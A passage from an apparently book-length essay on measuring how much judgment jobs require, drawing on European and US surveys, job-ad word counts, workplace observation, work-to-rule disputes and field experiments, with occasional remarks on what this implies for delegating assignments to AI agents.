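Answers on autonomy also vary widely between countries. SOLAS reports that the share of workers with a large influence on order or content ranged from 12 percent in Slovakia to 63 percent in Luxembourg. The mix of occupations explains only part of this. Among office clerks alone, Sostero found that 40 percent in Luxembourg had a high level of control over the content of their tasks, against less than 4 percent in Greece. The number of choices clerical work leaves open surely doesn't differ that much between the two countries. Sostero attributes such differences to how firms organise work and probably to national institutions and cultures, as one would expect from a measure of how much discretion workers are allowed.

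The European Working Conditions Survey has an item that better fits discretion demanded, on whether a person's main job involves solving unforeseen problems on their own. Such problems turn up whether or not the boss has granted any freedom, and an agent that only follows instructions would have to stop at many of them. In the 2015 round, roughly four in five workers in the EU said their job involved this.

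The item counts jobs, so someone who solves one unforeseen problem a month gives the same answer as someone who solves ten a day. Because nearly every job involves a surprise eventually, a measure like this quickly approaches its maximum. It is good evidence that few whole jobs can be done without judgment, but almost no evidence about how many individual assignments can.

For its *European Working Conditions Survey 2024*, the EU agency Eurofound (2025) interviewed 36,644 workers in 35 countries. In the EU, 46 percent of employees could influence decisions that were important for their work always or most of the time. The share ranged from 36 percent in transport to 62 percent in agriculture. Answers about cognitive demands varied more, with gaps between occupations of 62 percentage points for making difficult decisions and 49 points for performing complex tasks. A single figure for the whole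 workforce would therefore describe few occupations well.

### Ratings of occupations

O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of what jobs involve, provides figures for particular occupations. Sostero calls it the most widely used source in research on job tasks. It combines 41 general work activities, which apply to every occupation, with nearly 20,000 statements about specific tasks, such as applying fluoride to teeth. Its information comes from samples of workers and from experts.

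Two O*NET ratings look relevant. For "freedom to make decisions", workers rate how much freedom they have to decide without supervision, on a five-point scale from none to a lot. For "structured versus unstructured work", they rate how much freedom they have to determine their tasks, priorities or goals. Recent versions of O*NET call this second rating "determine tasks, priorities and goals", which describes it better. O*NET publishes each rating's average for each occupation.

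The second rating measures a worker's authority to set priorities, not how unstructured the work is, despite its older name. A worker with unstructured, badly explained assignments but no such authority would score low. The first rating combines two things that Dworkin separated, making a decision and having nobody check it, so close supervision might lower a job's score without taking any decisions away from the worker.

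Averaging by occupation also hides differences among workers in the same occupation. Clerks' control over content can differ tenfold between two European countries, so it can presumably differ a good deal between two American firms. Researchers sometimes apply the American ratings to European jobs, assuming that an occupation involves much the same tasks everywhere, which Sostero considers questionable. O*NET also updates its occupations at different times, so it is hard to infer changes in work from changes in the database.

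The US Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Requirements Survey*, which measures what jobs require rather than how much freedom they allow, found that in 2024 a supervisor was present for 56.3 percent of civilian workers and that 19.2 percent worked at their own pace. Neither figure directly measures judgment, because a supervised worker may have to make hard choices and a self-paced one may have none. But the bureau also records how often someone reviews the work. Its *Handbook of Methods* gives the example of fast food workers, whose work may be reviewed several times a day, and software developers, who may go more than a day without a review.

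### The time-span of discretion

The psychoanalyst and management theorist Elliott Jaques developed a measure of work in the 1950s while working with the Glacier Metal Company, an engineering firm in London. He divided every job into a prescribed part, where rules or instructions leave no choice, and a discretionary part, where the worker has to decide. He thought work felt heavy because of the discretionary part, which he measured by the length of time between reviews.

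To find a job's time-span of discretion, an interviewer goes through the job's tasks with the manager and works out how long the worker could be slightly too hasty or careless in each one before the manager would be certain to notice. The longest of these periods is the time-span. If a manager reads a typist's letters the same afternoon, the typist's time-span is a few hours. If a manager checks a sales analyst's reports within a day, but faults in the analyst's customer forecast would only show at the end of the year, the analyst's time-span is a year.

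Jaques reported that people in jobs with the same time-span tended to name similar amounts as fair pay, whatever their occupation, and proposed setting wages by time-span. Later researchers had mixed success in reproducing the link. Even a strong link would be hard to interpret, because senior jobs have longer time-spans, higher pay and more status.

The larger problem with using time-span to measure judgment is that it depends on how quickly mistakes come to light. An air traffic controller makes one difficult decision after another, but the time-span is short because a bad decision shows within minutes. A caretaker who fills in a boiler log that an inspector reads once a year has a long time-span and hardly any choices to make. If the firm began using software to compare the analyst's forecast with actual sales every Friday, the time-span would fall from a year to a week, though the analyst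 would still have the same choices to make. Time-span also leaves out how many choices the other tasks contain, because the longest task sets the figure.

Time-span does capture exposure. A badly settled gap that nobody notices for a year can do far more damage than one noticed the next day, so time-span belongs with the size of the loss, $L_i$, in the expected loss on an assignment. None of the surveys' questions about freedom covers exposure.

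### Counting words in job advertisements

Employers describe the work they want done in job advertisements, so this evidence doesn't depend on how free workers feel. In *The Growing Importance of Decision-Making on the Job*, Deming (2021) used advertisements to estimate that the share of US jobs requiring decision-making rose from 6 percent in 1960 to 34 percent in 2018. Nearly half of the increase came after 2007.

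For 1960 to 2000, Deming used classified advertisements from the *New York Times*, the *Wall Street Journal* and the *Boston Globe*, which Atalay and colleagues had collected and whose wording they had matched to O*NET's work activities. Deming picked three of those activities: making decisions and solving problems, developing objectives and strategies, and planning and prioritizing work. The words that signal them include "decision-making", "problem-solving", "judgment", "diagnosing", "planning", "prioritizing" and "goals". For 2007 to 2019, Deming used data from Burning Glass Technologies, a company that sorts the text of job vacancies into thousands of skills, and selected the skills that contained the same words and phrases. Deming weighted the advertisements to match the mix of occupations in each year and took five-year averages to smooth out noise.

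The share of advertisements counted as requiring decision-making depends on the word list, and the idea of a job that "requires decision-making" doesn't determine which list is right. "Must meet monthly sales goals" contains one of the listed words, but it describes a target that somebody else has set. In 2018, 34 percent of advertisements qualified. Suppose, as an invented example, that 12 of those 34 percentage points came from advertisements that qualified only because of words like "goals" and "planning". A stricter list would lower the figure to 22 percent. A looser list that added "takes initiative" and "works independently" to the original might add 15 points and raise the figure to 49 percent.

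Even if the word list stays the same, the share of advertisements that contain a listed word can rise because advertisements get longer. Newspapers charged for space, and employers can write much more in an online vacancy. If every sentence had a 3 percent chance of containing a listed word in both 1960 and 2018, an advertisement of two sentences would have a probability of $1 - 0.97^2$, or about 6 percent, of containing at least one, and an advertisement of fourteen sentences a probability of $1 - 0.97^{14}$, or about 35 percent. In principle, longer advertisements alone could produce the entire rise, but they are unlikely to explain all of it, since a large part of the rise appears in the online data after 2007, when the switch from newsprint was over.

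Fashion in wording could also have contributed to the rise. Sostero notes that online advertisements overemphasise positive and soft attributes, and "problem-solver" is a flattering term. Deming found that the rise shrank only slightly after allowing for shifts between occupations, or after leaving out managers, so it isn't simply due to America having more managers. Longer advertisements or more fashionable wording could still explain some of it, since either would raise the count within every occupation.

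Evidence beyond the word counts provides better support. Deming found that firms relying more on decision-making also asked for more experience, and that pay after the age of 35 grew faster in decision-intensive occupations. Full-time US workers' earnings peaked in their late 30s in 1960 and now peak in their mid-50s. Growth in decision-intensive occupations accounts for nearly half of the outward shift in earnings by age since 1980. The words therefore pick out a real difference between occupations, though the sixfold increase is much less reliable.

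Deming's definition of a decision is also close to what matters in delegated work. In Deming's model, an employer can specify a *task* in advance, but the worker chooses an *action* after seeing the circumstances. A nurse's job includes answering patients' calls, and nobody can specify beforehand what each call will require. Of the measures here that show change over time, only Deming's is meant to measure how much discretion work demands.

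### More decisions and less freedom

American employers ask for decision-making far more often than they used to, while British workers report much less influence over their tasks. Eurofound's *Trends in job quality* shows a similar contrast within a single survey. Since 2010, European workers have used their skills more and received more training, but they have become less able to apply their own ideas and influence how their workplace does things.

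Differences in place and period explain some of the conflict between the findings. There is no long American series on freedom to compare with Deming's, and the Federal Reserve figures, nearly identical in two years, are too few to establish a trend. In Britain, discretion hardly changed between 2001 and 2012, a period that includes the start of the steep part of Deming's curve.

People can also move into freer occupations while every occupation becomes less free. Suppose half of all workers are in professional jobs, where 60 percent have high discretion, and half are in other jobs, where 20 percent do. Overall, 40 percent have high discretion. Ten years later, professional jobs make up 60 percent of all jobs, but the shares with high discretion have fallen to 45 percent in professional jobs and 15 percent in others, so the overall share is 33 percent. Something like this may have happened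 in Europe. Sostero found that over the past decade employment grew in occupations with more autonomy and less routine, but workers report less scope for their own ideas.

The most important reason is that the demand for judgment and the permission to use it can move in opposite directions. Suppose the nurse's hospital introduces a protocol for common symptoms, a form to complete after every call and software that assigns the next patient. The nurse would have less influence over the work and would tell an interviewer so, but calls that fit no protocol would still need a decision. Eurofound found that 16 percent of EU workers already had a computer program allocating their tasks to a large or some extent, and 17 percent had one monitoring their performance. In financial services the figures were 34 and 35 percent, yet employees there were more likely than average to influence decisions important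 for their work (54 percent, compared with 46 percent).

Deming's model suggests why an employer might tighten control even as the work gets harder to specify. In the model, firms that give workers autonomy gain when workers adapt to the situation and lose when they misjudge it. If monitoring becomes cheaper or errors become more expensive, it becomes profitable to restrict workers more, even in unpredictable jobs.

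But the new rules may actually settle choices that workers used to make. Falling discretion would then be a sign that assignments are becoming more complete and that demand for judgment is falling. Repeated questions about procedures would help to test this, but the EU module ran only once. The British decline is probably the better measured of the two trends, because interviewers have put the same four questions to one national sample after another. However, those questions are about how much workers are allowed to decide. Deming's trend is more relevant because it concerns how much judgment work demands, though it relies on a cruder measure.

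### From jobs to assignments

All the surveys rely on what workers notice about their own work. An analyst with ten years' experience subtracts returns from the sales figures without thinking of it as a decision, and so would never mention it to an interviewer. The surveys therefore probably miss a lot of judgment that has become habit. Workers also overstate how much judgment they use, because most people would rather describe themselves as making decisions than as following orders. It's hard to say which error is larger.

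The other weakness is that every figure here describes a job, or an average over jobs, whereas people delegate individual assignments. Suppose two employees each complete twenty assignments a month. One has two that call for real judgment and eighteen that follow a script, and the other has ten of each. Both might say that they "often" choose how to do their work, and both would then count in the Federal Reserve's 55 percent.

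The difference between those two employees is most of what matters to a delegator deciding what to give an AI agent. The first employee's manager could give an agent eighteen assignments and keep two. If delegators choose this way, the work that reaches AI agents will demand less judgment than the average job. But many firms automated their most predictable work with ordinary software long ago, and the assignments that remain there may demand more.

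## What observers see when they compare instructions with the work done

Surveys miss the judgment that workers no longer notice they use. An observer who sits beside them with the written procedure can catch some of it, and anthropologists, ergonomists and management researchers have done this since the 1950s. They nearly always find people doing things the procedure doesn't mention, and sometimes things it forbids. They have more trouble telling how much of the difference was necessary for the work, since workers also take shortcuts and keep old habits.

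### Two studies of photocopiers

In the early 1980s the anthropologist Lucy Suchman, then at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, filmed people using a large photocopier for the first time. A computer attached to the copier displayed instructions one step at a time, and sensors registered when certain parts moved. *Plans and Situated Actions* (Suchman, 1985), a thesis that became a book in 1987, describes a pair of users with a bound document to copy. The instruction on the screen was to slide the "document cover" over the original. Instead, they shut the whole frame that holds bound documents. This returned the machine to an earlier state, and the screen went back to the instruction for opening the frame. The users took the change of display to mean that they had done the step correctly. One of them had doubts, having slid nothing to the left and "just banged it down", but they carried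 on.

Another pair wanted five copies. They had made one master copy and were waiting for the machine to produce the other four. After eleven seconds of silence, they concluded they would have to repeat the whole procedure five times.

A person standing beside either pair would have seen the mistake immediately, but the computer had only its sensors. Suchman argues that instructions are always incomplete because the reader has to connect the words to actual objects and actions. A shopping list names the items to buy, but not which aisles to walk down or how to choose between brands. In an earlier article on office procedures, Suchman (1983) called this kind of incompleteness "an irremediable fact".

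Instructions can leave things out without demanding much judgment. A shopping list leaves out the aisles, but few people need much judgment to find the butter. Suchman's first pair of users stumbled over a phrase that could refer to two different parts, and a label on the right part might have been enough to help them. Suchman also chose beginners and tasks known to confuse them. This was a good way to see how people follow instructions, but it can't show how often instructions fail.

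The technicians who repaired Xerox copiers were experts, but their instructions failed them too. Julian Orr, another Xerox anthropologist, studied them in the 1980s and published *Talking About Machines* in 1996. Stewart Brand's *The Soul of Maintaining a New Machine* explains one of the faults the technicians discussed. After Xerox fitted a new circuit board to one model, a short circuit in a dicorotron, a part that manages the electric fields used in copying, would make the machine crash and display the error code E053. The manual's entry for E053 listed components to replace, but not dicorotrons. Two technicians spent four hours on the fault. Eventually they kept the machine running long enough for a second code, F066, to appear, and its entry led them straight to the dicorotrons.

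This gap emerged only after the manual was written, and the technicians closed it for their colleagues by telling the story. Orr criticised the manual for leading technicians through a minimal series of tests without helping them to think about the machine. The technicians tried to work out what each test was for, and they valued the wiring diagrams because these let them trace the causes of faults themselves.

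Technicians didn't tell stories about routine repairs, though, so Orr's best material comes from the hardest part of the job. In *Organizational Learning and Communities-of-Practice*, Brown and Duguid (1991) concluded from workplace studies of this kind that people's actual work usually differs fundamentally from the manuals and job descriptions. Brown managed a laboratory at Palo Alto and had encouraged both Suchman and Orr, so the three works are less independent than separate citations would suggest.

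### Prescribed work and real work

French researchers had reached a similar conclusion decades earlier. The neuropsychologist Ombredane and the statistician Faverge selected adults for training courses, and found that their aptitude tests didn't match what real jobs involved. According to Daniellou (2005), in *The French-speaking ergonomists' approach to work activity*, their 1955 book laid the foundations of French ergonomics by separating what a task requires from how workers meet those requirements. Ergonomists came to call these prescribed work and real work, and long treated them as opposites. Daniellou notes that some later counted the prescription as part of real work, since workers have to cope with it along with everything else.

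The ILO Encyclopaedia's *Analysis of Activities, Tasks and Work Systems* (2011) lists several reasons why the work done differs from the instructions. Workers have different strategies, conditions fluctuate, chance events need a response, and planners often don't know the conditions in which people will do the task.

Even instructions for repetitive work leave things out. Teiger, Barbaroux and colleagues (2006), in *Quand les ergonomes sont sortis du laboratoire* ("When the ergonomists left the laboratory"), review research into women's work in the electronics industry between 1963 and 1973. On one assembly line that French ergonomists described, a worker took components from rows of trays in a prescribed order and inserted them into circuit boards. She was shorter than the designers had assumed, and no seat height let her both reach the top row and see the board closely enough to place the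 parts. She rearranged the trays several times as she learned the job, though her instructions didn't mention the reach problem or moving the trays.

Safety researchers now distinguish "work as imagined" from "work as done". Hollnagel (2017), in *Can We Ever Imagine How Work Is Done?*, argues that no one can prescribe work precisely, even in principle, because a procedure also depends on assumptions about the conditions in which people will carry it out. For example, Orr's technicians serviced a copier that Xerox had designed for fewer than 40,000 copies a month. Some customers made six or seven times as many, which soon caused faults that nobody had anticipated. Hollnagel allows for partial exceptions such as chip and drug manufacturing, where firms pay a great deal to keep conditions within narrow limits. A delegator can therefore narrow the gap between imagined and actual work without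 adding instructions, by making conditions more predictable, but this is worthwhile only where small deviations are very expensive.

Both pairs of terms describe the discretion workers use, whether or not the assignment requires it. If a sales analyst skips a required check, for example, the work as done differs from the work as imagined, even though nothing in the assignment called for skipping it.

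### Nurses and missing supplies

Tucker and Edmondson (2003), in *Why Hospitals Don't Learn from Failures*, recorded 194 failures in 239 hours of observing 26 nurses at nine hospitals, or about one every 74 minutes. Of these, 28 were errors, meaning tasks that someone did wrongly or unnecessarily. The other 166 were problems that got in the way of a prescribed task, such as missing information, broken equipment or a shortage of supplies. Nine in ten of the problems came from a breakdown in getting information or materials to the nurse.

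For 93 percent of the problems, the nurses did only what they needed to keep caring for the patient. One nurse who had run out of clean linen took some from another unit. The Harvard Gazette's *When problem-solving is a problem* (2002) adds that nurses tracked down physicians to confirm unclear medication instructions and repeatedly searched the nursery for security tags that had fallen off newborns' ankles.

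Most of this takes initiative but little inference about what anyone wants. The nurse who finds the physician is asking for clarification, and the one who fetches linen knows what is missing. Nurses also used a good deal of judgment in constantly reordering their tasks as patients' needs changed, which the count leaves out because reordering isn't a failure. So 194 is the number of obstacles, and the number of decisions that called for judgment could be higher or lower.

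The sample probably understates how often obstacles occur elsewhere, since the researchers chose eight of the nine hospitals for their reputation for excellent nursing. A third of the hours came from one small intensive care unit. *Operational Failures and Interruptions in Hospital Nursing* (Tucker and Spear, 2006), a follow-up at six American hospitals, recorded the activities of 11 nurses minute by minute and found an average of 8.4 failures per eight-hour shift, compared with about 6.5 calculated from the earlier figures.

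Tucker and Edmondson were critical of this resourcefulness. Nurses spent 33 minutes of an eight-hour shift coping with failures that the hospital could have prevented. The nurse who needed linen took several sets, which could have left the other unit short. Nurses rarely mentioned a problem once they had worked around it, so the people who could have removed the cause didn't hear of it. Tucker and Edmondson conclude that the ideal employee is a "noisy complainer", who fixes the immediate problem and also reports it.

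An agent that reported every missing item would at least supply information that these nurses kept to themselves, but the reports would help only if someone acted on them. One nurse recalled that colleagues used to suggest changes but gave up because nobody seemed to listen.

### Working to rule

Nurses, technicians and assembly workers fill gaps in their instructions all day. Working to rule, a form of protest in which staff do exactly what the rules say and refuse to do more, comes close to testing what would happen if they stopped.

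In July 1968 the American air traffic controllers' union told its members to keep aircraft exactly as far apart as the official standards required. Long delays followed, presumably because controllers had been letting planes fly closer together to keep traffic moving. In 1992 and 1993, workers at the A. E. Staley corn-processing plant in Decatur, Illinois, stopped volunteering what they knew about the equipment and waited for orders. Union supporters said production fell by about a third.

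The economist Alexandre Mas used resale prices for construction machinery to measure a less visible loss in quality in *Labour Unrest and the Quality of Production* (2008). Machines built at Caterpillar plants during labour disputes in the 1990s later sold for about 5 percent less than comparable machines, and Mas estimated the total loss at 400 million dollars or more. Caterpillar's workers worked to rule for part of that time, but they also went on strike and the company brought in replacements, so the discount reflects more than workers ceasing to use their own judgment.

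The output lost in a slowdown may not be worth much. In late 2014 and early 2015, New York police officers in a dispute with the mayor cut back sharply on stops, summonses and arrests for minor offences. Police output as it is usually counted collapsed, but Christopher Sullivan and Zachary O'Keeffe (2017) found that civilians reported slightly fewer major crimes during the slowdown and shortly afterwards.

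Strikers who work to rule do more than follow instructions. When British railway workers did this in 1972, the Court of Appeal held that they had broken their contracts. Lord Denning, one of the judges, compared it to hiring a man to drive you to the station who deliberately drives slowly so that you miss the train. The driver keeps to the letter of the agreement, but he has to know the purpose of the journey to spoil it. The railway's rule book also told staff to prevent avoidable delay, so the workers were choosing which rules to take literally.

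An instruction-following agent wouldn't look for the most damaging reading of a rule, although it might find it by accident. In that respect, working to rule exaggerates the harm such an agent would do. But strikers keep their skill and common sense, so a controller working to rule can still recognise an emergency and will certainly respond to it, which an agent without judgment might not do.

Many of these campaigns also include a ban on overtime, as the railway one did. Suppose a depot that normally runs 100 trains a day runs only 60 during a dispute. If 20 of the 40 missing trains needed a driver on overtime, and another 15 were lost because drivers made routine checks as slowly as possible, then only 5 were lost because nobody would sort out a problem the rules didn't cover. Figures for real disputes usually give only the total. They support the claim that organisations depend on cooperation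 beyond the rules, but they don't reliably measure how much of that cooperation is judgment.

### Katz and voluntary helpfulness

In *The Motivational Basis of Organizational Behavior* (1964), the social psychologist Daniel Katz argued that an organisation needs people to join and stay, to carry out their assigned roles dependably, and to do useful things that no role prescribes, such as helping a colleague, preventing an accident or suggesting an improvement. No planner can foresee every contingency, so Katz thought that an organisation relying on prescribed behaviour alone would be "a very fragile social system".

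Katz offered no measurements, but later researchers tried to measure what he described, calling it "organizational citizenship behavior". Podsakoff, Ahearne and MacKenzie (1997) studied 218 people in 40 machine crews at an American paper mill. Crews produced more and better paper when their members helped one another more. They also produced more when members put up with annoyances without complaining, but members' interest in the company's affairs made no difference. A 2009 review by Nathan Podsakoff and colleagues covered 3,611 work units and found that those with more citizenship behavior tended to have higher productivity and more satisfied customers. The links with performance were somewhat stronger in studies that followed units over time, which is some evidence that helpfulness causes the better results.

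Helpfulness and judgment overlap only partly. A mill could simply instruct its crews to help whenever another machine jams, and an instruction-following agent could obey. Putting up with annoyances without complaint is also how the nurses' problems stayed hidden, so a habit that raises output this month might keep it lower in the long run. This research supports Katz's claim that firms benefit from behaviour outside the job description, but it doesn't establish how much of that behaviour they could have written into it. (Field experiments that change how much discretion workers have give more direct estimates of its value.)

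### When departing from procedure does harm

Observers comparing work with the written procedure have also found many cases in which people should have followed it. In 2001 Peter Pronovost, a critical care specialist at Johns Hopkins Hospital, listed five steps that prevent infection when a doctor inserts a catheter into a large vein. Nurses watched the doctors for a month. The steps were simple and familiar, but the doctors skipped at least one with more than a third of patients, and they weren't doing so to adapt to unusual patients.

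Pronovost and colleagues then took a similar list to intensive care units, mostly in Michigan, and reported the results in 2006. Within 18 months the average infection rate fell from 7.7 to 1.4 per thousand days of catheter use. The study had no comparison group, and the programme also trained staff and gave nurses the authority to stop a doctor who missed a step, so we can't attribute the whole fall to the list. Urbach and colleagues (2014) found no significant fall in deaths or complications after 101 Ontario hospitals adopted surgical checklists. A checklist does little good if staff tick the boxes without carrying out the steps, and counting completed forms would not reveal whether they had carried them out.

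Workers can also depart from instructions because they believe they have found a better way. At a uranium-processing plant in Tokaimura, Japan, the approved method used a narrow vessel whose shape prevented a nuclear chain reaction. To save time, workers in September 1999 mixed the solution in steel buckets and poured it into a wide tank. A chain reaction started, and two of the workers died. The company had used buckets without official approval for years, which must have made the shortcut look safe, and the workers had little training in why the vessel's shape mattered.

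The workers at Tokaimura lacked the kind of explanation that Orr's technicians wanted from their manual. Workers who know the reason for a rule have some chance of recognising when it doesn't apply. Without that reason, they are usually safer obeying the rule or asking. Good judgment therefore includes leaving some choices alone, and an observer who treats every departure from procedure as a sign of good judgment will wrongly include the one at Tokaimura.

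### From episodes to a share of work

Tucker and Spear's study of nurses allows a rough estimate of how common gaps are in one job. The average task lasted 3.1 minutes, or about 155 tasks in eight hours. If each of the 8.4 failures in that time affected a different task, about one task in eighteen met an obstacle that the plan hadn't allowed for. Nearly every shift had at least one. Neither figure separates obstacles that required judgment from those that required only a routine fix, such as a trip to the supply room.

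Extending even this estimate to other occupations would take a great many hours of observation. The ILO Encyclopaedia describes a study that needed more than 100 hours in the operating theatre, plus interviews, to map the goals in an anaesthetist's job. Observers also tend to go where they expect to see something interesting, so their published cases aren't a random sample of work. And a job's demands can change within a day. The ILO Encyclopaedia reports that the ergonomist Sperandio found air traffic controllers switched to simpler strategies as traffic increased, so an observer who left before the busy period would have missed the change.

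## Field experiments that widen or remove discretion

Researchers can observe that people use judgment at work, but to measure how much that judgment is worth, they have to compare the same work done with more freedom and with less. Economists working with governments in Pakistan and India assigned the amount of freedom by lottery. Three other studies, of Nigerian civil servants, Indian state-owned firms and managers who hire service workers, use differences in freedom that arose without a lottery, which makes other explanations for their results harder to rule out.

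### Buying supplies in Punjab

When a government office in the Pakistani province of Punjab needs printer paper, a procurement officer chooses the seller and a monitor in a separate accounts office approves the purchase. The monitor is supposed to prevent waste and theft, but can also delay purchases. In *The Allocation of Authority in Organizations*, Bandiera, Best and colleagues (2021) worked with the provincial government to shift authority from monitors to officers, in an experiment with 600 officers in 26 districts. Officers in the autonomy group received cash they could spend without prior approval, and their monitors could request only documents on a fixed list, so the experiment widened officers' discretion partly by limiting that of monitors.

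The team also wanted to test a bonus for good value. If every officer with more authority had also received a bonus, the team couldn't have told which change caused any fall in prices. They therefore divided the officers into four groups by lottery.

| | Monitor keeps authority | Officer gains authority |
|---|---|---|
| **Ordinary pay** | Comparison group | Autonomy alone |
| **Bonus for good value** | Bonus alone | Autonomy and bonus |

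Comparing the two groups on ordinary pay gives the effect of autonomy, and comparing the two groups whose monitors keep their authority gives the effect of the bonus. In an invented example, a basket of supplies costs 1,000 rupees in the comparison group, 910 with autonomy alone and 980 with the bonus alone. If the two effects add up, officers with both should pay 890. If they pay 850, the bonus must work better when officers are free to act on it.

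The lottery matters because a government choosing for itself would probably give more freedom to officers it already trusted, and those officers might have paid less anyway.

Bandiera and colleagues found that autonomy alone cut prices by 9 percent without reducing quality. The bonus had little effect on average, but the effects of both autonomy and the bonus depended on the monitor. Autonomy saved more under monitors who tended to put off approvals until the end of the financial year, while the bonus lowered prices only under monitors who didn't cause such delays. This makes sense because an officer who can't get a purchase approved can do little to earn a bonus. An officer with a prompt monitor already has much of what Aghion and Tirole call real authority, and may only need a reason to look for a better price.

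Some of the 9 percent saving therefore comes from escaping an obstructive supervisor. Suppose half the officers had slow monitors and saved 15 percent, while the other half had prompt ones and saved 3 percent. The average would be 9 percent, but a manager who answers questions the same day should expect a saving closer to 3 percent. Officers in the comparison group also chose their sellers, so the experiment measures the value of extra discretion. The value of having any discretion at all could be much larger.

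### Choosing which factories to inspect

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat came closer to removing judgment. Gujarat has more polluting plants than its Pollution Control Board can visit regularly, so the board decides where to send its inspectors. It might use this discretion to catch the worst polluters or to leave favoured firms alone.

*The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) reports an experiment that added inspections the board could not direct. According to the research network J-PAL's account, also titled *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, 481 of the 960 plants were in the treatment group and 479 in the comparison group. Each treatment plant was guaranteed one inspection in the first quarter of the year and had a 66 percent chance of another in each of the next three quarters, or about three a year. Treatment plants were inspected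 more than twice as often as comparison plants.

The plants improved their compliance only slightly. Inspectors found fewer extreme violators on the random inspections than on the board's own inspections, which suggested that they were now spending much of their time at fairly clean plants.

The treatment changed both the number of inspections and how plants were chosen, so the experiment alone could not separate their effects. Duflo and colleagues used its results to estimate a model in which the board sees an imperfect signal of each plant's pollution and sends inspectors where it expects them to reduce pollution most. When the board chooses plants, half get fewer than one inspection a year, while those it expects to be dirtiest may get ten. In simulations, inspections that the board assigned reduced pollution three times as much as the same number assigned at random.

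The threefold figure depends more on the model than the finding about compliance does. It is still a rare estimate of what judgment adds compared with none, because a lottery picks which plants to visit without considering the purpose of the visits. Most delegators could do better than a lottery, though. For example, the board could tell inspectors to visit a plant twice as often if it failed its last inspection. If that rule reduced pollution twice as much as random visits do, judgment would reduce it only 1.5 times as much as the rule, compared with three times as much as random visits.

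Duflo and colleagues also found that the board had poor information about pollution, and that better monitoring would reduce emissions. Inspectors' discretion was valuable despite this, and would probably be more valuable with better information.

### Finished projects in Nigeria

Such lotteries are rare, and researchers more often compare organisations that already differ. Rasul and Rogger (2018), in *Management of Bureaucrats and Public Service Delivery*, studied 4,700 public projects in Nigeria, using independent engineers' assessments of how much of each had been completed. They also surveyed management practices in the 63 civil service organisations responsible for them.

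In a 2013 working paper, Rasul and Rogger found that organisations that gave their staff more autonomy completed more of their projects. An increase of one standard deviation in autonomy (a typical difference between organisations) went with an 18 percent higher completion rate, whereas the same increase in the use of incentives and monitoring went with a 14 percent lower one. Part of their explanation is that officials do many different things and incentives are badly targeted, which is much the same problem that Holmstrom and Milgrom described.

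This study is observational. Capable officials may get more freedom because they finish their projects, and organisations in trouble may get more monitoring. Suppose capable organisations finish 70 percent of their projects and weak ones 40 percent, however much freedom they have. If ministers give freedom mainly to the capable ones, autonomy will appear to raise completion even though it has no effect. The Nigerian result agrees with the one from Punjab, but by itself it is weak evidence that loosening control would get more projects finished.

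### State-owned firms that no longer had to ask

In 1997, India gave some managers of state-owned firms discretion over larger decisions than where to buy paper, such as whether to build a factory. Before then, they needed approval from a committee that included officials from the ministry in charge of the firm. Under the new programme, a firm with three consecutive years of profit and a positive net worth could apply for the right to make its own decisions on capital spending, training and retirement schemes, and joint ventures, with limits on the sums involved, and only notify the government.

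Kala (2024), in *The Impacts of Managerial Autonomy on Firm Outcomes*, followed 165 of these firms from 1992 to 2009. Kala compared the 89 firms that met the profit and net worth conditions before the programme began with the 76 that did not, and measured how the difference between the two groups changed after 1996. The comparison used eligibility rather than actual autonomy because the government might have picked the most promising firms to receive autonomy. About three-quarters of the eligible firms later received it.

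Eligible firms' value added (sales minus materials, power and fuel) rose by 5.4 billion rupees relative to the others. Average value added across all the firms was 9.6 billion. Eligible firms' capital rose by 11 billion rupees and their wage bill by 756 million. But Kala found no improvement in productivity, the amount a firm produces from given inputs. The estimate was negative but very imprecise. The managers seem to have used their freedom to build larger firms, without making them more efficient.

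Their choices also went against some of what the government wanted, so whether autonomy "worked" depends on whether it is judged by its effects on managers, customers or workers. Markups, the gap between prices and costs, rose by about half of their average level. The chance that a firm was building housing for its employees in a given year fell by 14.5 percentage points, compared with an average of 15.2 percent.

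Several checks support Kala's view that autonomy caused these changes. Eligible firms that never received autonomy showed no such effects. Neither government ownership nor manager turnover changed detectably, so the same managers apparently made different decisions once they no longer needed permission.

Kala also tested whether autonomy had larger effects where managers and the government disagreed more. Most dividends go to the government, while managers would rather reinvest the profits, so Kala classed a firm as high in conflict if it had paid dividends in every profitable year before the programme. Value added rose by 6.8 billion rupees in the high-conflict firms and 3.6 billion in the others. But the high-conflict firms were larger, and the increases were similar as a share of each group's average value added, at 55 and 52 percent. By the same measure, the wage bill rose by 72 percent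 in the high-conflict firms and 9 percent in the others. Conflict seems to affect how managers spend money more than the value they add.

### Managers who overruled a hiring test

Even managers who want what their employer wants can misjudge. Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018), in *Discretion in Hiring*, studied 15 firms that hired for low-skilled service jobs, similar to data entry or call centre work. Turnover was a serious problem, and the median worker left after 99 days. The firms adopted an online test that rated applicants green, yellow or red by how well they were likely to do. They encouraged hiring managers to consider the rating but let them overrule it.

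Introducing the test increased how long new workers stayed by about 25 percent. Locations adopted the test at different times, so Hoffman and colleagues could compare workers hired with and without it while accounting for changes over time. Managers kept their discretion, so this gain came from giving them better information.

The study uses an exception rate to measure how often managers overruled the test. The rate is the number of pairs in which the applicant with the worse colour got a job and the one with the better colour did not, divided by the largest number possible. Suppose five green and five yellow applicants compete for two jobs. A manager who hires one of each passes over four greens for the yellow, which makes four exceptions. Hiring two yellows would pass over five greens twice, which makes ten, so the manager's rate is 40 percent. The average across groups of applicants was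 22 percent.

Managers who overruled the test more often made worse hires, not the better ones we would expect if they did so only when they knew something it had missed. A manager whose exception rate was one standard deviation higher hired people who stayed 6 to 7 percent less time, even compared with other managers at the same location. Hoffman and colleagues also looked at green and yellow applicants whom a manager had passed over for a red one but hired in a later month. The greens stayed roughly 14 percent longer than the reds hired ahead of them, and the yellows 12 percent longer. Managers weren't trading longer stays for higher output either. Firms recorded output per hour for about a quarter of the hires, and among these, workers hired by managers with more exceptions produced no more than others.

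The data's main weakness is that they don't include job offers, so a manager whose green applicants all turned the job down looks the same as one who ignored the test. The result held when considering only groups with at least as many green applicants as jobs, where it is less likely that all the green applicants turned the job down.

These managers all kept their discretion, however, so the study can't show that a strict rule would have done better. Some managers may have had good private information, and Hoffman and colleagues warn that limiting discretion could demoralise people. They also cite studies in which managers' and reviewers' judgment was useful in more skilled work. Overruling a test is probably a worse idea when the job is one simple task and the manager never supervises the person hired.

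### Knowing more and wanting the same thing

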